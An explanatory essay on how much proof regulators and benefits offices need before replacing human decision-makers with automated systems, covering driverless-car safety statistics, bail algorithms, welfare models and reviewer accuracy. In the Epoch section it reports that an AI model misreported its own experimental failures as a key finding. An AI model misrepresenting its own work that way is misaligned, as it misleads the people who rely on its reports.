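In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Imagine a driverless fleet with exactly that death rate. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, a researcher needs a record so clean that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. So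 *Rⁿ* must equal 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 275 million miles

Human driving would lead to three deaths on average over about 275 million miles, so a fleet that was no safer would be quite lucky to have none. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it allows no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the original test. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving, at 95% confidence, that it was safer. That would take the hundred cars over 500 years.

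Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they are easier to study. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 3.9 million miles without an injury to pass the simple test, and 161 million miles to prove a 20% improvement. A regulator who demands "95% confidence that the cars are safe" could require a couple of months of driving or several centuries, depending on what counts as safe.

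The 95% is a scientific convention, not a figure derived from the harm that a bad car or a long delay would do. A test at 50% confidence, which car makers sometimes use for components, takes about 64 million miles without a death, and a test at 99% takes about 420 million. If a regulator treats 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the cars are safer, the break-even formula implies that wrongly approving them is 19 times as bad as wrongly keeping them off the road. The two aren't the same, because the probability also depends on other evidence, such as how the cars do in simulated emergencies. Kalra and Paddock accept that keeping a safer car off the road would be a serious error but describe it as "perhaps less concerning to stakeholders", though it should concern the people whom human drivers would go on hitting.

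Since test-driving alone can't prove safety before release, Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, tests of particular scenarios, and pilot studies. They also want regulators to plan to collect evidence, review it on a schedule, and revise the rules. In a later presentation, Kalra describes a trade-off between taking risks and reducing uncertainty. The more miles a fleet drives among the public, the sooner everyone learns how safe it is, but the more people it can hurt if it is dangerous.

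### The cost of waiting for near-perfection

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for cars that are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of all driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.

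In the other modeled future, regulators insisted on near-perfection and self-driving cars arrived in 2040. People trusted them more and adopted them faster, so the cars did 80% of all driving within 30 years. By 2070 they had saved 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than with early release. In all 500 modeled futures, releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run, and in most it also did so in the short run.

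*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, which describes the model behind these estimates, explains that the model doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. Users supply those assumptions, and the model calculates the resulting deaths, so the estimates are not forecasts.

The most important assumption is that cars get better by driving among the public, so keeping them off the road also slows their improvement. That was reasonable in 2017, when developers had small fleets with safety drivers. But if a company could make its cars 90% safer with five more years of simulation and supervised testing, the wait for near-perfect cars would last five years instead of twenty, and far fewer people would die because of it. The length of the delay accounts for most of the difference between the two futures, and a regulator could dispute it without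 rejecting the rest of the model.

The cars released under the early policy also really are 10% safer, so the estimate addresses how much safer the cars should be, but not how a regulator could be sure that they were. By the formula in the 2016 study, proving a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. A hundred test cars would need more than 2,000 years to drive that far, but it is less than 2% of the distance Americans drive in a year. So a regulator who wants to release the cars as soon as they are slightly safer has to do so before anyone can prove that they are, and gather the proof afterwards.

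RAND quotes Kalra as saying that the right bar for driverless cars is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, and that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. In the break-even formula, the risk of a backlash makes *L* larger. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had worked on Google's driverless car project, but said that neither he nor the companies influenced the study.

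### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, now has far more evidence than anyone had when RAND did its research. It analyzed 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. These figures include injury crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was in the Waymo.

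The difference is much too large to be luck, so the remaining doubts are about the comparison. Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and published the data for others to check. It adjusted the human figures upwards because an estimated 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, reached the conclusion in its title from a separate analysis of about 50 million driverless miles.

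The evidence on injuries, then, would meet almost any standard of proof a regulator could reasonably set for the city streets where Waymo operates. The evidence on deaths is less conclusive. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 for human drivers, or 95% fewer. But Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone, so it doesn't report them separately.

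Waymo's total is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but mileage alone isn't enough to pass RAND's test. The test also requires a record without any deaths, and its benchmark is a national death rate that includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes.

A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because the same crashes often cause both. It doesn't guarantee one, since a car could avoid most common crashes and still have a rare fault that kills. A regulator might accept that small risk, because requiring separate proof about deaths would mean more injury crashes while the evidence was collected. Waymo's cars are in about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would be.

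The record is also weaker evidence about future versions of the software. The 271 million miles combine many versions, and Waymo explains that separating them would leave too few miles for each version. The company relies on a separate review before it releases a new version. Anyone approving an updated benefits system would face the same difficulty, because part of the system's record would come from earlier versions.

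### Which driver the car has to beat

Ordinary people often want driverless cars to be much safer than the average driver. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people in China for "How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?" (2019). They asked some respondents whether a given death rate was acceptable for driverless cars, and asked others the same question about ordinary cars. By comparing the answers, they estimated that people would tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. About half of the respondents hoped for one hundredth of the present risk.

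Waymo's cars already meet the lower of these thresholds for injuries, since human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes. But the survey was about deaths, and nobody has shown that large a reduction in deaths.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reported three studies with more than 4,500 participants in "How safe is safe enough?" (2021). They found that people demand extreme levels of safety from self-driving cars partly because they distrust algorithms and partly because they think they drive better than average. Someone who believes that will expect a car that is only as safe as the average driver to be less safe than they are.

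Most drivers can be safer than average, because a small number of drunk or reckless drivers cause a large share of crashes and raise the average crash rate. A sober, attentive driver who switched to a self-driving car that was only 10% safer than the average driver might well be less safe. Keeping that car away from everyone would still be a mistake, because it would most help people who would otherwise drive drunk.

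Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. British courts already convict people of careless driving when they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver, so the Act holds the software to roughly the standard the law sets for everyone. That standard is well above average driving, because the average includes drivers who fall short of it, but well below perfection.

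Nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers. Police can count the crashes in which a driver was drunk, but nobody measures how many miles people drive sober and paying attention. Waymo judges how well its cars avoid collisions against a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the road, but says it can't turn this into a comparable crash rate for the same reason.

When a legislature raises the bar, it takes longer to prove that anyone has met it. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If those crashes caused the same share of all deaths, leaving those deaths out would lower the benchmark from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need about 466 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. This estimate is crude because it still counts the drunk drivers' miles and some of the crashes would have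 happened anyway. Until there is proof, the British government will have to decide what evidence is good enough.

### Narrowing a permission

California approves driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing and another for deployment, which lets a company offer its technology commercially (California DMV, 2021). Rules approved in April 2026 require makers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

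Such a test can reveal only glaring faults. At the human death rate, about one test in 1,800 of that length would include a death, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence of safety. The department also applies other safety criteria, but much of the protection has to come from its power to change a permit when it learns more.

Within a year, it used that power both to loosen and to tighten the limits on Waymo. In November 2025 it widened the area where Waymo could operate, CBS News reported, and that same month Waymo began offering public rides on freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, filed a recall in June describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed work zones, and resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route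 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Later that month it issued two recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each recall apparently covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had fixed one of the problems before filing the notice and was still working on the other.

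The freeway ban is consistent with Waymo's safety record, because the 82% figure doesn't cover freeways. The department let the cars stay on city streets, where the evidence for them is strong, and removed them only from the roads where it was missing. A total ban would have sent many passengers back to human drivers, who have about three more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars.

The department had good reason not to wait for an injury. According to Rivers, the recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. But road workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so *L* is large. The incidents had also continued after a recall that was supposed to stop them, which is strong evidence that the first remedy had failed. Whether the cars were worse than human drivers remains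 open without knowing how many freeway miles they drove and how often people make the same mistake.

The department could act quickly because the change was easy to reverse. Waymo can keep every car off the freeway by changing its software, and its passengers can take a slower route or find a human driver. A benefits office that finds a serious fault in its system can switch it off just as fast, but claims will pile up unless the office has kept enough caseworkers to decide them.

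Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must now prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can resume freeway driving. Potter adds that the department has given no timeline. Without a stated standard, the requirements could keep changing, which could discourage a company from testing at all.

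A standard would be easier to set here than for deaths because incursions are much more common. Waymo had 11 in 40 days. If it drove the same daily mileage for about 109 days without one, the reasoning behind RAND's 275 million miles would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least nine-tenths. The department might want a longer period because several cars sometimes enter the same closure, so the incidents are not independent. Waymo would also need more time with a smaller fleet, and it would have to count every time the specialist behind the wheel stopped a car from driving into the cones.

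## Comparing the machine with the people it would replace

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police forces have counted crashes for decades. Few benefits offices have counted their caseworkers' mistakes, so an office that wants a human baseline usually has to measure it. For a full comparison, the office names the outcome that matters, measures how well its caseworkers do, runs the system alongside them without using its decisions, and then lets its decisions take effect for some claims. The supplier's case for replacing the caseworkers can fail at any step after the first, but only the last step comes close to proving it.

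### Naming the outcome

The office first has to define a correct decision. Past decisions are the easiest standard to use because they are already on file, but they include the caseworkers' mistakes. If the caseworkers got 8% of claims wrong, a system that matched every past decision would score 100%, and a system that made no mistakes would score 92%.

It is better to ask a panel of experienced reviewers whether each decision was correct under the law. They should read the whole file, phone the claimant where necessary, and not know whether a caseworker or the system made the decision. The panel will also make mistakes, and if it is wrong about 5% of claims, a perfect system will seem to have a 5% error rate. If the reviewers learned the job from the same faulty manual as the caseworkers, they will mark the caseworkers' errors as correct. Tribunal rulings carry more authority but cover only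 the claimants who appealed.

The office also has to decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful award. Suppose that in 100,000 claims the caseworkers make 3,000 wrongful refusals and 5,000 wrongful awards, while the system makes 6,000 wrongful refusals and no wrongful awards. The system makes fewer mistakes, but if a wrongful refusal counts three times as much as a wrongful award, the weighted total is 18,000 for the system and 14,000 for the caseworkers, so the caseworkers do better. The office has to set this weight before the comparison is run, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can choose the one that suits them.

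### Measuring the caseworkers

The panel estimates the average error rate by rechecking a random sample of ordinary decisions. A sample of complaints would miss most overpayments, because people rarely complain about money they should not have received.

The office can learn a lot about inconsistency without a panel. Suppose it gives the same 500 files to two caseworkers who don't know about each other, and they disagree about 70. If the law allows only one answer for each file, at least one caseworker is wrong each time they disagree. That makes at least 70 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, an average error rate of at least 7%. The rate may be higher, because both can make the same mistake.

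The office can also ask a caseworker to re-decide a file she decided some months ago. If caseworkers contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the cause is probably haste or tiredness, and a second reading might help. If each is consistent but they differ from one another, some of them are applying the rules differently, and a manager can correct that in an afternoon. A fair test would then compare the system with the caseworkers after that correction, since the office could get the improvement without buying anything.

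Bias is harder to measure. A lower success rate for one group doesn't establish it, because a smaller share of that group may qualify. The office should compare how often the caseworkers wrongly refuse people in each group. A random sample may be too small for this. If 4% of claimants belong to a minority, a sample of 1,000 files will include about 40 of theirs, with perhaps three mistakes among them, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The office would need to recheck extra files from that group.

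All this tells the office how good its caseworkers are, but not whether the system would be any better.

### Running the system silently

In a silent run, the system decides each new claim at the same time as a caseworker, and nobody handling the claim sees the system's answer. The claims should be new so that the developer can't have adjusted the system to fit them.

To find out which does better, the panel only needs to read the claims on which the system and the caseworker disagree, because where they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose they disagree about 800 of 10,000 claims, and the panel sides with the system 500 times and the caseworkers 300 times. The system has made 200 fewer mistakes, so its error rate is two percentage points lower, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. The panel should still read some of the claims on which they agreed, since any mistakes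 that the system has learned from the caseworkers will be among them. The office also needs to correct the wrong decisions it finds, so that it doesn't knowingly leave people without money for the sake of an experiment.

A silent run can show that the system would make fewer mistakes on the claims the office now receives, but not how people will behave once the system makes the decisions. It also works badly when a decision prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right.

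### The record since 1954

Psychologists have been making comparisons like these for over seventy years. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas, for example in predicting which prisoners would break parole. The formulas nearly always did at least as well as the experts. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way".

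The preface relied on William Grove and colleagues' 2000 review of 136 studies, "Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction". The review found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest, the two were similarly accurate, and the main advantage of a formula was that it cost less.

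One likely reason is that a formula, unlike a person, gives each fact the same weight every time. Meehl also gave the best-known example of a case where a person predicts better. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, similarly says that judges may use facts about a case that a tool never receives, while the tool may use the recorded facts more consistently.

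Given this record, an official should expect a decent formula to predict at least as well as the staff do, which is a reason to run a trial. But the record isn't evidence about a particular supplier's system, and it comes mostly from studies in which the researchers could find out afterwards what had happened.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Judges deciding on bail have to predict whether a defendant will come back to court. Suppose they release 600 of 1,000 defendants and 90 of the 600 fail to appear. An algorithm would also release 600, but it would jail 100 of the people the judges released and release 100 of those they jailed.

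| | Failures if judges decide | Failures if the algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| 500 whom both would release | 50 | 50 |
| 100 whom only the judges release | 40 | 0 (in jail) |
| 100 whom only the algorithm would release | 0 (in jail) | unknown, from 0 to 100 |
| Total | 90 | 50 to 150 |

The algorithm does better than the judges only if fewer than 40 of the last 100 defendants would have failed to appear in court if released. That number is unknown because those defendants were in jail.

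The data don't show how many failures there would have been among the 100 defendants whom only the algorithm would release. If they failed as rarely as the 500 whom both would release, they would add 10 failures, giving the algorithm 60 to the judges' 90. But the judges may have jailed them for reasons missing from the data, such as a remark in court about leaving the country. If 45 of them would have failed, the algorithm would have 95 failures, five more than the judges. A supplier who reports only that defendants approved by its algorithm failed 10% of the time has left out these 100 people, whose outcomes determine whether the algorithm does better than the judges.

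Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that it affects an algorithm's training as well as its testing. If judges release a certain kind of defendant only when a parent comes to court, and the data don't mention parents, the algorithm will learn that all such defendants are safe to release.

Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan. A benefits office mostly avoids it, because a person's eligibility for a disability benefit doesn't depend on the office's decision. A panel can therefore recheck a refusal as easily as an award.

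### Why two bail studies disagree

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on a large set of past New York City bail cases. They counted chiefly missed court dates as failures, because that was the risk New York law told judges to consider. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce failures by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures.

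To get around the missing outcomes, the researchers used the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and one releases 800 in 1,000 while the other releases 700. The algorithm picks 100 more defendants to jail from the lenient judge's 800. Because the lenient judge released the remaining 700, the researchers know how many of them failed and can compare that number with the failures among the strict judge's 700.

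This comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it can't show what would happen if people whom even lenient judges jail were released. For their headline figures, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. The algorithm also never decided a real case.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result from Dane County, Wisconsin. The study examined the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. In 1,891 cases, the researchers chose at random whether the judge would see the recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of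 Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first known real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions.

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Researchers can't measure the error rate in either group of defendants, but random assignment lets them measure the difference between the two rates. The groups are alike, so about the same share of each would behave well if released. If the judge correctly releases ten more of these people in one group than in the other, about ten fewer in that group must have had to post bail needlessly.

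The PSA never decided alone in the trial, but the data still limit how well it could have done. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see its recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the judge released without a deposit, and release for 89 people on whom the judge imposed bail. About 5% of defendants in the trial committed a new violent offence, which would be 47 in a group of 943. Under the assumptions most favourable to the PSA, that all 47 were among the 195 and none of the 89 would have been violent, the PSA would have been right in 136 of the disputed cases and the judge in 148.

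Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have misjudged significantly more people than the judge on violent crime. It would also have imposed more needless cash bail for each of the three risks they looked at. They then asked how much worse needless bail would have to be than a wrong release for the judge to be the better choice. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that, the data didn't show which was better. They tried every ratio from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

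The two studies probably disagree mainly because one algorithm was stricter than the other. Kleinberg and colleagues could hold the number of people in jail constant, so their algorithm did better than the judges by choosing better whom to jail. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants in those 943 cases, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Much of the PSA's poor result came from that harshness. The county could have changed the formula to recommend bail for only 25%, and the PSA might then have done better.

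The algorithms also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues' had learned complicated patterns from a great many local cases, whereas the PSA is a short checklist.

The Dane County comparison also somewhat disadvantages a strict tool. The PSA's recommendation covers three risks, but the researchers checked it against one at a time. If it recommends bail for a man who then misses court but hurts nobody, the recommendation counts as an error in the comparison on violent crime. The judge's decisions were scored the same way, but the judge imposed bail less often than the PSA recommended it. Ben-Michael and colleagues had only about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present the results as an illustration of their method.

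Given the same facts, Llama 3, a language model from Meta, was also harsher than the judge. That is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. A court considering one of them, or any other tool, needs to compare that tool, at the cut-off it would use, with its own judges, because it can't rely on either bail study.

### Testing the system live

In a live test, the office assigns claims at random to the system or to caseworkers and records what happens to the claimants, such as how long they wait, how many win an appeal and how many fall behind with the rent. This can prove that using the system changed those results in that office during the trial. A fault that turns up once in ten years could easily not appear during the trial, and the results may not hold for another office or for the supplier's next version of the system.

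Live tests matter because accuracy doesn't guarantee a benefit. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, reasoned that a rule to help doctors diagnose illness is worth having only if patients do better or the hospital saves resources without harming them. They looked for randomised trials of such rules and found 27. According to *Man and machine*, risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions about bail and sentencing.

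A system that would clear a year-long backlog may be acceptable even if it makes slightly more mistakes than the caseworkers. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether its accuracy is close enough to theirs. Before the trial starts, the office chooses a margin, the largest loss of accuracy it would accept. The system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin.

Suppose the caseworkers get 8.0% of claims wrong, the system gets 8.1% wrong, and the margin is one percentage point. With 10,000 claims on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 points better to 0.9 points worse, so the system passes. With the same error rates but only 1,000 claims on each side, it runs from about 2.3 points better to 2.5 points worse, so the system fails. A supplier could truthfully say the smaller trial found "no significant difference", but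 small trials often find none even when the system is a good deal worse, so that result doesn't show that the system is within the margin.

The margin needs a justification, just as a standard of proof does. It should also always be measured against the original human baseline. If each new system is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the one before it, five replacements could raise the error rate from 8% to 13% without any of them failing its trial.

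The best recent example comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. They mainly compared how many women had an *interval cancer*, one that screening didn't catch and that appeared before the next round. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

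There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, but the difference could easily be luck. The data are consistent with anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. AI support therefore passes with a margin of 20%, but the trial would have been inconclusive with a margin of 10%. The radiologists with AI found more of the cancers at screening, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms. Interim results also showed that AI cut their reading work by 44%. A hospital that is short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence.

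The trial tested AI as support for radiologists, not as a replacement for them. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. A person still read every image. The AI took over only the decision about whether a second radiologist was needed. The trial's success is good evidence for letting the AI make that decision, but it doesn't show how many cancers the AI would miss without a radiologist.

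### Amsterdam's welfare model

From 2021, Amsterdam tried to build a fair algorithm for detecting welfare fraud. The model, Smart Check, was trained on past cases and used 15 pieces of data to pick out applications for an employee to investigate further. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that Dutch authorities use, the city promised to determine after a pilot whether this approach was "better for Amsterdam citizens".

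When tests showed that the Smart Check model was biased, the city revised it and piloted it on real applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city found in the pilot that the model was still not fair and effective, and that some bias remained, including against women. The city then scrapped the model.

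Amsterdam had therefore placed the burden of proof on the model before the pilot, and it kept to that when the model failed, even though it had spent a lot of time and money. The standard of proof, "better for Amsterdam citizens", was much vaguer. It set no limit on bias, and a city keener on the model might have judged the same results a pass.

The pilot also shows why the office should require more than tests on past cases. Amsterdam had thought the revised model was good enough to try on real people, and it found the remaining problems only during the pilot. The city scrapped the model, but it would have to measure its employees' choices in the same way to know whether they choose whom to investigate more fairly.

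### Language models compared with judges

Large language models can now read a whole case file, so researchers have begun to give them the same cases as judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to American federal judges and to students. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but sympathy did not, and the same was true of the students. Sympathy did influence the judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

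It isn't obvious whether GPT-4o or the judges did better. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes the newspaper's comment that the result highlights either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom". GPT-4o came closer to the right answer if the law makes sympathy irrelevant, but it did worse if judges are supposed to soften the law in hard cases. Testing a newer model on the same appeal would not settle this, because people disagree about what a good decision is.

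Researchers can test other qualities without settling that disagreement. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how far AI advocates of differing ability could persuade 20 versions of an AI judge. The judges included large and small models, and some had more or less time to reason. Some were models that an office can run on its own computers, which it may prefer for security even though they tend to score lower on standard tests.

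Persuadability matters to a benefits office because a claimant with a skilled adviser shouldn't win a claim that someone else would lose on the same facts. The office could prepare a well-written and a badly written version of a claim with the same facts, give both to the system, and see whether the decision changes. It should run the same test on its caseworkers, who are probably influenced by good writing too.

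### Benchmark scores and real work

Developers usually advertise a model with its scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why these scores can mislead an employer. Many benchmarks compare a model with earlier models instead of with people. They tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train a model specifically to score well on a benchmark.

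Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on the group's own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

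The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had handed it in. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone relying on that report would have had to know enough to spot the mistake.

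Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. An employer who relied on that index alone could therefore have replaced staff with a model that couldn't do the job well enough.

The test may make the models look worse than they are as replacements. Epoch compared them with the standard it expects of its staff, whose own first drafts may not always meet it. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. The scores therefore measure performance on work that was still hard for AI, not the share of Epoch's work that AI can do.

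### Signs of a rigged comparison

Either side can rig a comparison, sometimes without meaning to. An official can look for these signs in a report from a supplier or from the caseworkers' union:

- *Ideal humans.* The report compares the system with what the manual tells caseworkers to do, or with an expert who had all day to read one file. This flatters the caseworkers. The official should ask how often they are wrong on an ordinary day with an ordinary pile of claims.
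- *Average humans where experts decide.* Suppose the office sends its hardest claims to specialists, who get 9% of them wrong. Ordinary caseworkers would get 20% wrong and the system 12%. A supplier who compares the system with ordinary caseworkers can announce a large improvement, but using it on those claims would make things worse.
- *A proxy outcome.* The report measures something easier than the outcome that matters. Fewer appeals, for example, could mean that the system makes better decisions, or that its refusal letters are so confusing that people give up.
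- *A test on old data only.* The developer may have adjusted the system until it did well on those cases, and the rules or the claimants may have changed since. The official should ask for results on claims that arrived after the developer stopped making changes.

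## Checking whether a human reviewer makes up for missing proof

An office that has no sound comparison can still adopt a system under a common compromise called *human review*, in which a person checks the system's decisions and may overturn them. Supporters say the office then needs less proof about the system because the reviewer will catch its mistakes.

Governments have relied heavily on this idea. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found no policy that required an agency to test before launch whether its reviewers could do the job.

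The compromise therefore replaces the unproved claim that the system is accurate with the unproved claim that the reviewer will correct its errors. The second claim holds only if the reviewer notices errors, has the time and authority to overturn them, and leaves correct decisions alone.

### How good the reviewer has to be

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. A caseworker reviews them all and corrects 30% of the errors, leaving 350, but also wrongly overturns 5% of the 9,500 correct decisions, creating 475 new errors. The office ends up with 825 wrong decisions, compared with 500 without review.

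To do any good, a reviewer who corrects 150 decisions must spoil fewer than 150 of the 9,500 correct ones, or about 1.6%. More generally, if the system gets a share *e* of claims wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, review helps only if the share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils is below

*c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

The limit gets tighter as the system improves. For a reviewer who always catches 30% of errors, it looks like this:

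| System's errors in 10,000 claims | Errors the reviewer corrects | Share of correct decisions at which review stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 7.5% |
| 500 | 150 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3% |

An easier way to check a reviewer is to find what share of the decisions they overturned were wrong. If a claim can only succeed or fail, overturning a decision either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overturned decisions were wrong. In the example, the caseworker overturned 625 decisions, and only 24% of them were wrong. A panel can estimate this share from a sample of overturned decisions, even if nobody knows the system's error rate.

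As with appeals, review that creates more errors than it corrects can still be worth having if wrongful refusals do enough harm. Even in the best case, where the caseworker corrects only wrongful refusals and creates only wrongful awards, a wrongful refusal would have to do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a wrongful award. An office that wants to justify review this way should tell its reviewers to check only refusals.

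### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the evidence against it. In a 1992 flight simulator study described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), three-quarters of the pilots followed an automated checklist's incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake.

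Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. An office that gives reviewers more time per claim may help those who don't open the medical report, but it will do less for those who read the report and assume the system is more likely to be right.

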